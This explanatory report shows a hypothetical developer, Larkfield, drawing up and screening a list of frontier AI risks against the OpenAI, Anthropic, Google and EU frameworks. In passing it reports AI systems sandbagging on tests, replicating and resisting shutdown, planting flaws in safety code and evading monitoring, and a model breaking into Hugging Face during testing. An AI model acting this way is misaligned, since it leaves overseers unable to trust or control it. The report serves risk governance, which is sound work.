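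The experts also considered a scenario with pragmatic, cost-effective precautions. Five risks stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralisation.

These probabilities may well be too high. The participants were specialists in AI risk who had not been chosen for their forecasting accuracy, and people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than their colleagues. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but for a much stricter definition of catastrophe, such as 800 million deaths. The exact figures matter less for drawing up a list, because Larkfield only needs to know which risks are serious enough to include.

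All the experts in the study were also asked to name their three greatest concerns. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it ranked eighth of the 24 categories by this measure, but only twentieth by severity. This category matters to Larkfield because it probably covers much of what could go wrong between a chatbot and a lonely user. A company that listed only potential catastrophes could easily leave it out.

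Asking who is responsible doesn't shorten the list much, because experts gave developers of general-purpose AI a median responsibility score of 4 or 5 out of 5 on nearly every risk.

*Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, is much shorter. The paper reports a growing consensus on three areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; advanced cyber threats; and advanced autonomous behaviour, such as an AI system pursuing aims that conflict with human intentions. These risks remain after developers have applied tests such as severity and irreversibility, so Larkfield should put them aside until it has screened its own list.

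These sources also define "catastrophic" differently, which matters to anyone combining them. An incident that killed 60 people could be catastrophic under SB 53, but in the Delphi study it would count as "substantial", the middle of five levels. The United Kingdom's National Risk Register, which the forum cites, sets the threshold at more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds in damage.

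### Looking for risks that nobody has listed

All these lists contain only risks that somebody has already thought of. The EU code and the forum's report both describe ways to look for others, though the forum notes that only some developers research unknown or emerging risks.

In threat modelling, Larkfield's staff might start with a disaster, such as a cyberattack that crashes a financial market, and work backwards to what a model would have to contribute. Or they might start with something the model has just learned to do and ask who would want to exploit it. The Frontier Model Forum recommends combining the two approaches. Developers can then examine the most promising ideas in workshops with specialists and in tabletop exercises, where participants act out how a crisis might unfold.

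Threat modeling can identify a danger before any model is capable of causing it, but it depends on what the participants can imagine. Developers adapted the method from cybersecurity and national security, so it is better at identifying adversaries than at identifying gradual, unintended harm.

In red-teaming, testers attack or provoke a model to find its faults. Much of this work checks for known dangers, such as whether the model will explain how to make a nerve agent. In open-ended red-teaming, testers follow up anything odd, without a fixed target. The EU code, in the copy published by the Future of Life Institute, requires open-ended testing "with a view to identifying unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties".

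Such testing is good at uncovering strange behaviour that nobody predicted, but much worse at finding harm that takes months or thousands of users to appear. For example, a tester who pretends to be lonely for an hour learns little about how the chatbot affects a teenager who talks to it every night. Models may also behave differently under test, and the code requires developers to guard against "sandbagging", in which a model hides what it can do.

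Records of incidents provide the best evidence that a risk is real. Larkfield should include near misses and incidents involving other companies' models. The code notes that information about an incident is often scattered, and that companies may lose or overwrite it before they realise an incident has occurred. Larkfield therefore has to start keeping records before anything goes wrong. The code also suggests anonymous reporting channels, rewards for people who find bugs, and monitoring of public forums and known malware.

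Incident records don't include disasters that have never happened. They also miss victims who don't know that AI was involved. If an agency wrongly refuses someone a benefit, that person may never learn that Larkfield's model played a part in the decision, and so never complain to Larkfield.

Outside experts can fill some of these gaps. A microbiologist knows which steps in growing a pathogen are difficult, and a lawyer who represents benefit claimants knows how agencies make mistakes. The forum suggests consulting people in fields a developer doesn't already cover. The code's methods also include interviews and surveys of ordinary people, among them vulnerable groups.

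The risks a company hears about depend largely on which experts it asks. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their participants may have been especially worried about risks in their own fields. If Larkfield invites only biologists and security researchers, it will hear about pathogens and malware, and perhaps nothing about benefit claims.

### Larkfield's eight candidates

Larkfield begins with the EU's four risks, which also cover two of the worries its managers raised. The worry about a coding agent destroying a customer's code against instructions falls under loss of control. The worry about a fraudster falls under manipulation, which Larkfield defines to include both political deception and scams aimed at thousands of people.

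The chatbot's manager suggests listing harm to vulnerable users as a candidate risk. The company's records support including this risk, because they contain several near misses in which a friend or relative stepped in. Larkfield adds theft of the model to the list after reading the state laws.

Larkfield's threat modellers find the seventh candidate risk by starting with a coup and working backwards. A leader who wants to seize power illegally normally needs officials and soldiers to cooperate, and some may refuse. Saeri and colleagues cite a similar argument, that power stays dispersed partly because states need people's labour and consent. An AI model could do much of the officials' work without objecting, and the company already sells to governments.

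The last candidate risk starts as the government manager's concern that an agency might wrong a citizen. A lawyer Larkfield consults points out that banks and employers also use its model to sort applicants, so the company broadens the entry to cover any customer whose system discriminates.

| Candidate | Who or what causes it | Place in the EU code and state laws |
|---|---|---|
| Help with biological or chemical weapons | A malicious user | One of the EU's four; in the state definition |
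| Cyberattacks by users | A malicious user | One of the EU's four; the state definition seems to require that no human is supervising |
| Loss of control | The model | One of the EU's four; in the state definition |
| Mass manipulation | A malicious user, or the model | One of the EU's four |
| Harm to vulnerable chatbot users | The model, without anyone intending it | Public mental health is an EU example |
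| Theft of the model | An outside attacker or an employee | A critical safety incident in the states if someone is hurt |
| Help in seizing power unlawfully | A user with political or military power | Concentration of power is an EU example |
| Discriminatory decisions by customers' systems | A customer's ordinary use of the model | Non-discrimination is an EU example |

The first entry is shorthand, since the EU code and the state laws also name radiological and nuclear weapons. Larkfield tests for those under the same heading.

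Larkfield's staff record reputational harm as a possible consequence of several entries, especially harm to chatbot users, theft and discrimination, rather than as a separate entry. They treat an order to withdraw the model the same way, because a regulator could issue one after almost any of the eight listed risks occurred. The list covers only harm that involves the model. The finance department keeps a separate register for risks such as a supplier cancelling its contract, and the board should see both the list and the register.

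Larkfield's entries for theft and weapons still overlap, because a thief might use a stolen copy of the model to make a weapon. Larkfield keeps them separate because preventing a break-in at its data centre takes different work from refusing a dangerous request. To avoid counting the same deaths twice, it records any harm done with a stolen copy only under theft.

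## Screening the candidates

Eight candidate risks are too many for Larkfield's board to watch closely. OpenAI has published an unusually explicit test for shortening such a list. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the April 2025 version of its frontier safety framework, makes a capability a tracked category only if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- **Plausible:** OpenAI can identify "a causal pathway for a severe harm in the capability area", and frontier AI is what makes it possible.
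- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests of capabilities that "closely track the potential for the severe harm".
- **Severe:** at least one plausible threat model ends in "the death or grave injury of thousands of people", or in hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
- **Net new:** without frontier AI, existing tools (such as those available in 2021) could not bring about the outcome "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost".
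- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** once the outcome happens, people feel the severe harm immediately, or nobody has a feasible way to prevent or repair it.

OpenAI's threshold for severe harm is far above the 50 deaths in the state laws. The company set it high to give the worst risks attention in proportion to their size, and it handles lesser harms through other safety work. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the framework's thresholds to classify a new model.

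OpenAI wrote these criteria for its engineers rather than its directors, but Larkfield's board can still use them if it knows what they leave out.

### A second tier for risks that fail

A risk that fails one of the criteria may still end up in what OpenAI calls a research category, if it could cause or contribute to severe harm. For these the company develops threat models and tests, and publishes summaries where feasible. There are five:

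- long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction;
- sandbagging, or hiding ability during tests;
- autonomous replication and adaptation, which includes surviving, copying itself and resisting shutdown;
- undermining safeguards, for example by planting flaws in safety code;
- nuclear and radiological weapons.

Some of these can affect a release indirectly. If a model is sandbagging, OpenAI must find a way around it or assume that the model's capabilities match a cautious upper estimate. If a model shows long-range autonomy and has crossed a threshold in a tracked category, staff must report on the safeguards against misaligned behaviour.

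A second tier is a good idea for Larkfield too, because otherwise nobody would be responsible for a risk that narrowly failed the screening. But a developer can also use such a tier to put off dealing with awkward problems. OpenAI promises periodic reviews of its research categories but sets no deadline for promoting or dropping one.

### What each criterion removes

A risk has to meet all five criteria, so doing well on one can't make up for failing another. For example, a slow, treatable harm that eventually killed a million people would fail, even though a sudden one that killed five thousand could pass.

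Screening for **plausibility** keeps a company from spending its testing budget on vague fears. It favours harms with a short, clear pathway, such as a terrorist getting laboratory advice from a model and releasing a pathogen. It works less well when harm builds up from thousands of small decisions, as it might if officials relied on a model until none of them could check its work. A company that does little threat modelling will also find few risks plausible, because nobody has written down the pathways.

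**Measurability** is a practical criterion because a capability threshold is useless if no test can show that a model has crossed it. But measurability depends on the state of testing, and a risk is no less dangerous for being hard to test. Nuclear weapons are the clearest example. OpenAI tracked them in 2023 and moved them to its research categories in 2025. It cited the physical obstacles to building one, including access to fissile material, and said that nobody can fully study the subject outside a classified setting. The obstacles are a reason to worry less, but the secrecy only makes the risk harder to assess.

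Measurement also fails for risks that have tests. During testing in 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Constantin reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model because, according to its chief scientist, the company had underestimated what the model could do.

**Severity** is the easiest criterion to defend, given how little time a board has, but it is hard to decide which deaths to count together. OpenAI's definition doesn't require the deaths to come from a single event, so a developer could choose whether to add up deaths from separate incidents. Suppose a chatbot's habit of agreeing with desperate people led to one extra death a year for every 100,000 users. With the same fault in its model, a company with ten million users would be responsible for 100 deaths a year, well below the bar, while a company with 500 million users would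 be responsible for 5,000, which is above it.

The **net new** criterion stops developers from treating every harm found on the internet as an AI risk. If someone can find a recipe for poison in a library, a model's refusal to provide it achieves little. Read strictly, though, the criterion also excludes old harms that AI makes much larger, such as fraud. The definition seems to allow for these by mentioning scale and cost, and OpenAI relies on that allowance to include cyberattacks. One reason it gives for tracking them is that a model could automate existing attacks and increase their volume. Someone could say the same of scams, so whether a harm counts as new depends largely on how the person assessing it describes it.

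The last criterion reserves advance preparation for harms that a company can't correct afterwards. If a model causes harm slowly, its developer can withdraw it, retrain it or change the rules. The criterion therefore excludes most slow harm, including lost skills and gradual unemployment, on the assumption that somebody will notice and act in time. Because of the word "or", slow harm still qualifies if nobody can repair it. But the criterion excludes harm that people could repair and probably won't, because it is profitable or hard to see.

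### The reasons Anthropic and Google DeepMind give

The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from September 2023, set the same severity bar, defining catastrophe as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It counted only "direct damage rather than broader societal processes where AI may play an indirect role". Anthropic called those processes important but outside the document's scope. Indirect harm is usually slow, so this limit has much the same effect as OpenAI's last criterion, and both would exclude job losses. But Anthropic based its limit on how the harm comes about and didn't mention speed.

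Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) also states that risk governance should be "proportional, iterative, and exportable". These are sensible principles for managing risks, but they don't help developers choose between risks such as pathogens and propaganda.

Google DeepMind calls its capability thresholds critical capability levels. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explain in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that the company sharpened their definitions in September 2025 to identify the threats that need the strictest governance. The main criterion is therefore severity, and the announcement doesn't require a harm to be new or sudden. In April 2026 the company added a lower tier, tracked capability levels, to catch less extreme risks earlier, whereas OpenAI's second tier is mainly for risks that it can't yet test properly.

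### Persuasion: tracked, dropped and listed again

These differences led OpenAI and Google DeepMind to reach opposite conclusions about much the same persuasion risk in the same year.

OpenAI (2023) made persuasion one of the four tracked categories in the first version of its framework. Its reasoning was economic. Strong persuasion is rare because it takes a lot of human effort, but a model could produce content up to its own level of skill at almost no cost. OpenAI set out four levels of risk:

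| Level | How persuasive the model is |
|---|---|
| Low | As persuasive as a poor-quality article |
| Medium | As persuasive as typical human writing, or a conversation with an average person |
| High | As persuasive as someone able to bring about change across a whole country |
| Critical | Able to convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest |

Under its 2023 rules, OpenAI could release only models that scored medium or lower with safeguards in place, and could continue developing only those that scored high or lower. OpenAI warned that a model at the critical level would be a powerful weapon for controlling states and interfering with democracy.

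In April 2025 OpenAI dropped its persuasion category. According to the *Preparedness Framework*, persuasion doesn't fit the criteria, and many of its problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". OpenAI doesn't specify which criterion persuasion fails, but it points to its definition of severe harm. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company would instead rely on its Model Spec (which sets out how its models should behave), limits on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse such as covert influence operations.

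The need for society-level solutions is a weak reason for OpenAI not to track persuasion. Pandemics need them too, and OpenAI still tracks biology, even though it commits in the same framework to contribute to pandemic preparedness if a model reaches the critical level there. OpenAI also didn't make persuasion a research category. It did make autonomous replication one, saying that the threat models were not yet mature, and it could have said the same of persuasion.

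Researchers who study persuasion also consider it a potentially severe risk. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) argues that someone who gained control of a widely trusted AI system could run mass persuasion campaigns and, in extreme cases, influence election results. Under OpenAI's bar for severe harm, a stolen election would count only if people died or the economy suffered.

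In September 2025, by contrast, Flynn and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced a critical capability level for harmful manipulation. It covers models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour "systematically and substantially" in high-stakes settings, where the misuse could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm "at severe scale". This is narrower than OpenAI's old category, because a model that persuades people with good evidence isn't manipulating them. A representative said in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) that the company had already built tests with human participants.

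In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with California's SB 53 and the EU code. The framework brings back harmful manipulation, listing it as a systemic risk because it is one of the code's four compulsory risks. The framework also uses the state laws' lower threshold for severe harm.

The inclusion of manipulation has little practical effect so far. OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of the other three risks and divides each into tiers. It sets no tiers for manipulation, calls its approach to that risk "exploratory", and prefers to monitor products after release. In announcing the document, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework, which does not list manipulation, "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

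### How far models can persuade

Most of the evidence comes from survey experiments, in which people state an opinion, talk to a chatbot instructed to change it, and then state their opinion again. For example, in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Models told to pack their case with facts were 27% more persuasive than models given a basic instruction. In one of the paper's experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained a month later. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

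In the same study, a small open model with extra training software that picked out the most promising replies became about as persuasive as GPT-4o, a leading commercial model. A propagandist who can't use Larkfield's model may therefore have a cheap alternative, so a developer may not be able to control this risk alone.

Chen and colleagues compared chatbots with real campaign advertising. In their first experiment, with 12,988 people, chatbots raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by about 20 percentage points on average, while a video of 30 to 60 seconds raised it by 13.5. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a conversation takes much more attention than a short video.

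*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test, in which models competed against 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues and were paid to prepare. They shifted opinions by 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated topic did, and AI beat them by a further 4.6 points. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a human, it lost its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching. AI also raised more than three times as much money for charity as professional canvassers did. These results support calling the risk net new, because speed and volume are what a model adds.

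*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people, in which AI raised the rate at which people signed real petitions by 19.7 percentage points. The AI's effects on attitudes did not correlate with its effects on behaviour, so a developer that tests only whether its model changes people's minds could misjudge what the model gets them to do.

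Google DeepMind's own research points to a similar problem. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India, in conversations about public policy, finance and health. Some participants talked to a model instructed to use manipulative tactics, some to a model that had a hidden goal but no such instructions, and the rest read information cards. The model could change beliefs and behaviour, but how often it used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict whether it succeeded. Results also varied by subject and country. So manipulation is measurable, but no single cheap test is enough, and few companies could recruit ten thousand people before every release.

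The best evidence on the other side is a field experiment, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026). In most studies, researchers pay people to discuss a chosen topic, so the results don't show how often such conversations would happen on their own. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla instead built a chatbot and had American voters use it for a month before assigning 3,160 of them to three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each member's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

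| | Eight weeks of stealth | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift in a hypothetical vote | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

After five weeks, the stealthy chatbot had mentioned basic income to only a third of its users, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the platform. Even then, 40% never heard the argument. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies.

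This is good evidence against the fear that a developer could secretly change its users' political views, at least on one issue over two months. It is less relevant to the fraudster Larkfield's managers worry about, because a scammer brings up money unprompted and the victim may think they are talking to a person.

On the present evidence, OpenAI can reasonably hold that persuasion falls below its current threshold, because none of these experiments comes close to showing that it could cause thousands of deaths. That position would be harder to defend under the company's 2023 scale, where a model that beats champion debaters is above the medium level, though nobody has shown that it can change a whole country. Because OpenAI dropped the category, it did not have to decide whether such a model was still safe to release.

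### Larkfield's candidates

Larkfield's staff put all eight candidates through OpenAI's criteria. A question mark means that a reasonable colleague could disagree.

| Candidate | Plausible | Measurable | Severe | Net new | Instantaneous or irremediable | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with biological or chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Passes |
| Cyberattacks by users | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes? | Yes | Passes |
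| Loss of control | Yes | Yes? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Passes |
| Mass manipulation | Yes | Yes? | No? | Yes? | Yes? | Fails one |
| Harm to vulnerable chatbot users | Yes | No? | No? | No? | Yes | Fails three |
| Theft of the model | Yes | No? | Yes? | Yes | Yes | Fails one |
| Help in seizing power unlawfully | Yes? | No | Yes? | Yes | Yes | Fails one |
| Discriminatory decisions by customers' systems | Yes | Yes | No? | No | No? | Fails three |

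Several of these verdicts are close. Loss of control meets the measurability criterion only if Larkfield trusts its tests to catch a model that hides what it can do. OpenAI tracks just one part of this risk, AI that speeds up AI research, and leaves autonomous replication in its research categories.

Theft fails the criterion because the criterion concerns tests of what a model can do, while the chance of a break-in depends on Larkfield's locks and staff. OpenAI deals with theft by requiring stronger security as models become more capable, so it never needed a category for theft.

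A successful coup might kill no one and leave the economy intact. Larkfield's staff gave it a hesitant "yes" for severity because coups often turn violent, but they mainly fear the loss of self-government, which the criterion doesn't cover.

Changing one criterion can change the list. If Larkfield drops the measurability criterion, the list grows from three risks to five, adding theft and the seizure of power. If it keeps measurability but lowers the severity threshold to 50 deaths or $1 billion, and no longer requires the harm to come from a single incident, it adds manipulation instead, because a wave of scams could easily cost victims that much. Dropping either of the last two criteria adds no risks, because the candidates that fail them also fail on severity. Reading "net new" strictly would remove cyberattacks, which almost every developer tracks.

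Harm to vulnerable chatbot users is still screened out under any one of these changes, even though it is the only one of the eight candidates for which Larkfield already has records of near misses. A test for sudden, unprecedented disasters will tend to miss harm that is already happening to one person at a time.

The board therefore uses the five criteria to decide what to test before each release. It decides what stays on the list by asking a broader question of its own, whether a risk threatens the company, its purpose or outsiders. Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control stay on the list. So do manipulation, theft and the seizure of power, and for each of these three a named employee has six months to propose a way of measuring it. The board also keeps harm to chatbot users, because people could die and the chatbot brings in 40% of revenue. It hands discrimination to the legal department,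 reasoning that wronged applicants can usually get a decision reversed. The lawyer who raised the issue objects that many applicants will never find out they were wronged, and the board agrees to reconsider once it has seen what other developers track.

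## Which risks the leading developers track

After screening, Larkfield's board had seven risks left, and it had agreed to reconsider an eighth, discrimination, once it knew what other developers track. The board started with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which make the strongest public models. All three have set thresholds for biological and chemical weapons and for AI that automates AI research, but they disagree about most of the other risks.

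OpenAI has one list for its own use, the Preparedness Framework, last updated in April 2025, and another for regulators, the Frontier Governance Framework, added in May 2026. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect in July 2026 and was still current in early December. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is at version 3.1, from April.

In the table, "tracked" means that the developer has set a threshold, and "watched" means that it studies the risk without one.

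| | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Google, Frontier Safety Framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Tracked | Tracked | Tracked |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Watched | Watched | Absent | Tracked |
| Cyberattack | Tracked | Tracked | Absent | Tracked |
| AI research automation | Tracked | Tracked, within loss of control | Tracked | Tracked |
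| Loss of control | Watched, in several pieces | Tracked, mostly on trial | Tracked | Tracked, at a lower tier |
| Manipulation | Absent | Watched | Absent | Tracked, on trial |
| Others | None | None | Automated research in other fields, such as weapons and energy: named but not yet tested | None |

The most surprising omission from Anthropic's policy is a threshold for cyberattacks, because the company plainly takes them seriously. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* lists them with biological risk and loss of control as dangers that automated research could make worse. They are also one of four risk categories in the legislation that Anthropic (2026) proposed in June. The most likely reason for the omission is that the policy sets a very high bar for severity. It uses "catastrophic risk" for harms such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and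 most cyberattacks, even expensive ones, are much less severe.

The three companies treat nuclear and radiological weapons differently. Google puts them under the same threshold as chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI stopped tracking them, citing secrecy and scarce materials, and now only studies them. Anthropic added a threshold in March 2025 that covered all four kinds of weapon, but its current thresholds mention only chemical and biological ones.

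### How the thresholds differ

Even where all three companies track a risk, one model could cross one company's threshold and stay below another's. For biological and chemical weapons, the lowest threshold that would require strong safeguards at each company is roughly as follows:

- At OpenAI, the model gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021.
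- At Anthropic, the model significantly helps people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use weapons that could cause a catastrophe.
- At Google, the model helps attackers with low to medium resources enough to add "expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI.

OpenAI's staff can treat their question as a test of ability and compare what novices achieve with and without the model. Google's staff also have to estimate how much harm would follow, which depends on how many people want to attack and how good the defences are. Google's kind of threshold is closer to what a director wants to know, but it is harder to test than OpenAI's because two honest analysts could estimate that harm very differently.

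The date of the comparison matters too. If novices using the tools of 2021 had a 1% chance of making a weapon, and each new model added two percentage points, the chance would be 11% after five models. A developer that compared each model only with its predecessor would find a small increase every time. OpenAI avoids this problem by using a fixed date. Anthropic does something similar for its higher biological threshold, which concerns new kinds of weapon. It asks whether a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of a few hundred leading specialists, whom the team would need if the best AI models were still those of 2023.

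The thresholds for automated AI research vary even more. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level if, compared with 2024, it helps researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. The "Critical" level requires either a superhuman research agent or progress at five times the 2024 speed for several months. Google has one threshold for AI that has substantially accelerated AI progress, and another for AI that can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost.

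Anthropic's threshold is harder to reach than OpenAI's "High" one. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the second condition is not met if AI tools only keep progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed, because there would be no particular reason to expect runaway acceleration. This is a sensible way to watch for runaway progress, but a company that needed AI to keep progress steady would already depend on it for much of its research, so its board would have a problem of control even if the pace looked normal.

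These differences affect how real models are classified. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol together in November 2026, but according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), only Astra reached the "High" level for self-improvement. An assistant as good as a mid-career engineer would fall far short of Anthropic's threshold.

### Several routes to loss of control

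Anthropic addresses loss of control most directly, and its threshold depends on how people use a model as well as what it can do. The threshold covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have wide access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. A model that is below the threshold at a firm that uses it to draft letters might therefore exceed it at an AI company that lets the model help train its successor. Anthropic expects the problem to arise first inside large AI companies.

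Google begins with a lower-tier threshold it calls stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches it when it understands its own deployment and can get around basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out the model "significantly undermining human control". Google then periodically reassesses the risk, including from its own internal use of the model. Google's higher thresholds for automated research cover the more severe cases.

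The Preparedness Framework has no tracked category for loss of control, so OpenAI addresses it through other capabilities. It says it tracks self-improvement partly because very fast progress could outpace its oversight, including its control of the AI system itself. It also notes that a model skilled at hacking and able to act on its own for long periods could break out of its test environment or disable monitoring, which would leave OpenAI unable to manage the other risks. Other aspects of loss of control, such as a model resisting shutdown or hiding its abilities, are research categories.

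The break-in at Hugging Face, a cyberattack caused by a loss of control, illustrates the difference between these approaches. A developer that lists abilities will ask whether its model can hack, while one that lists loss of control will also ask whether the model might hack without being told to. These questions need different tests, since a hacking test with the safeguards switched off shows little about what the model does unprompted.

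OpenAI has since begun to address this in a third document, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026). The paper sets out early guidelines for the evidence OpenAI thinks developers should have before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward). The guidelines also cover how to investigate misaligned behaviour. A director who read only OpenAI's two lists would therefore miss part of what the company does about loss of control.

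### What happens when a model crosses a threshold

A threshold is of little use to a board unless crossing it triggers some action. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires sufficient safeguards before a model at the "High" level is released. At the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified them.

Google requires a review before release, supported at the higher thresholds by a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. The reviewers may consider other companies' models. If a rival has already released an equally capable model with few protections, they can reason that Google's release adds little danger. OpenAI allows a narrower version of this argument. It may relax its safeguards in response to a competitor's release only if it says so publicly, judges that overall risk won't meaningfully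 increase, and stays more protective than the competitor.

Anthropic's policy now separates what the company plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic does not promise to meet the industry-wide standard if other developers don't. It argues that if careful developers stop while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace. That may well be true, but the other developers could each make the same argument, and then nobody would stop.

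Anthropic keeps some firm commitments. If the company clearly leads the field and can't make a strong case that the risk from a very capable model is contained, it will delay the model as needed. It also publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months, which its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally approve. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on what competitors are doing, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the report.

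Under Google's framework, by contrast, a model that reaches none of the thresholds automatically counts as an acceptable risk. This rule is practical, but it means the framework can't hold up a release over a danger that has no threshold, though Google's other safety policies might.

Thresholds also determine how well a developer guards a model against theft. Google recommends a level of security for each of its critical thresholds, and *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* notes that the April update raised the level for misuse risks, adding protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. The recommendation for fully automated AI research is much stricter. Google decided against anything stricter than the misuse standard for manipulation, partly because the harm would come more slowly and society would have time to defend itself.

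OpenAI's criteria exclude harms that are both slow and repairable from the list of tracked risks. Google keeps slow harms on its list but devotes fewer resources to protecting against them. Google's approach seems better for a board, because someone still has to test for these risks and report on them.

### Other developers

Other companies' 2025 frameworks show how differently a developer can draw up its list, though some of these companies may have revised them since.

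In its February 2025 framework, Meta started from catastrophic outcomes and asked whether a model would uniquely enable someone to cause them. The framework covered cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. One of its cybersecurity outcomes was widespread economic damage from long-running scams, which most developers would place under manipulation or leave out. Larkfield's managers had worried about this kind of fraud.

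Microsoft and Amazon published frameworks in the same month. Both covered offensive cyber operations and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Microsoft's third category was advanced autonomy, meaning the ability to complete expert-level tasks alone. Amazon's was automated AI research, which Microsoft included among those expert-level tasks.

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, named loss of control as a category of its own in August 2025, alongside malicious use. It attached a number to it, too. The company would deploy a model only if it lied less than half the time on a test of honesty under pressure. This at least measures how a model behaves and not just what it can do, but a model that lied 49% of the time would have passed.

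In July 2025, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, published a framework that sets red lines for outcomes developers must prevent and yellow lines as early warnings. An accompanying study tested models in seven areas. Three were cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and persuasion and manipulation. The other four concern some form of loss of control: uncontrolled AI research, strategic deception, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems.

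NVIDIA and Cohere paid more attention to how customers use a model. In its 2025 framework, NVIDIA scored a model by its intended use, abilities and degree of autonomy, and listed unlawful discrimination at scale alongside weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. Cohere, which sells AI to businesses, included discriminatory outcomes and insecure code among the harms of ordinary use. Under this approach, a hiring tool and a laboratory assistant can get different assessments even if they run on the same model. This approach works best when the developer knows its customers. OpenAI can't foresee everything that hundreds of millions of people will do with a chatbot, so it has more reason to start from what the model can do.

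### OpenAI's two lists

OpenAI tracks risks in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement under its Preparedness Framework. Its Frontier Governance Framework lists the EU code's four compulsory risks. Laws and the EU code directly shaped this second list, and OpenAI reuses some of their wording. It describes weapons risks with the EU code's phrase about lowering barriers for malicious actors. Its definition of loss of control combines the EU code's wording with the California law's clause on acts that would be crimes if a person committed them.

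The tiers under these headings show how much work went into each one. Tiers 2 and 3 for weapons repeat the Preparedness Framework's "High" and "Critical" thresholds almost word for word, and the tiers for cyber offence do much the same. The weapons heading includes nuclear and radiological weapons, but the upper tiers describe only biological and chemical threats.

OpenAI set new tiers for loss of control. At Tier 2, a model does the work of a human expert and can reliably evade several kinds of monitoring, including monitoring of its written reasoning. At Tier 3, it outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can no longer reliably detect it escaping human control. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory except where they concern self-improvement, which it already tracked, and it set no tiers for manipulation. The law added two risk categories, but OpenAI had thresholds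 ready mainly for the risks it had already chosen to track.

Each framework contains a condition for release. Under the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI won't deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels until it has added enough safeguards. In principle, this condition could block a model that the Preparedness Framework would allow, for example one that was unusually good at evading oversight. But OpenAI refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of how it decides on deployment.

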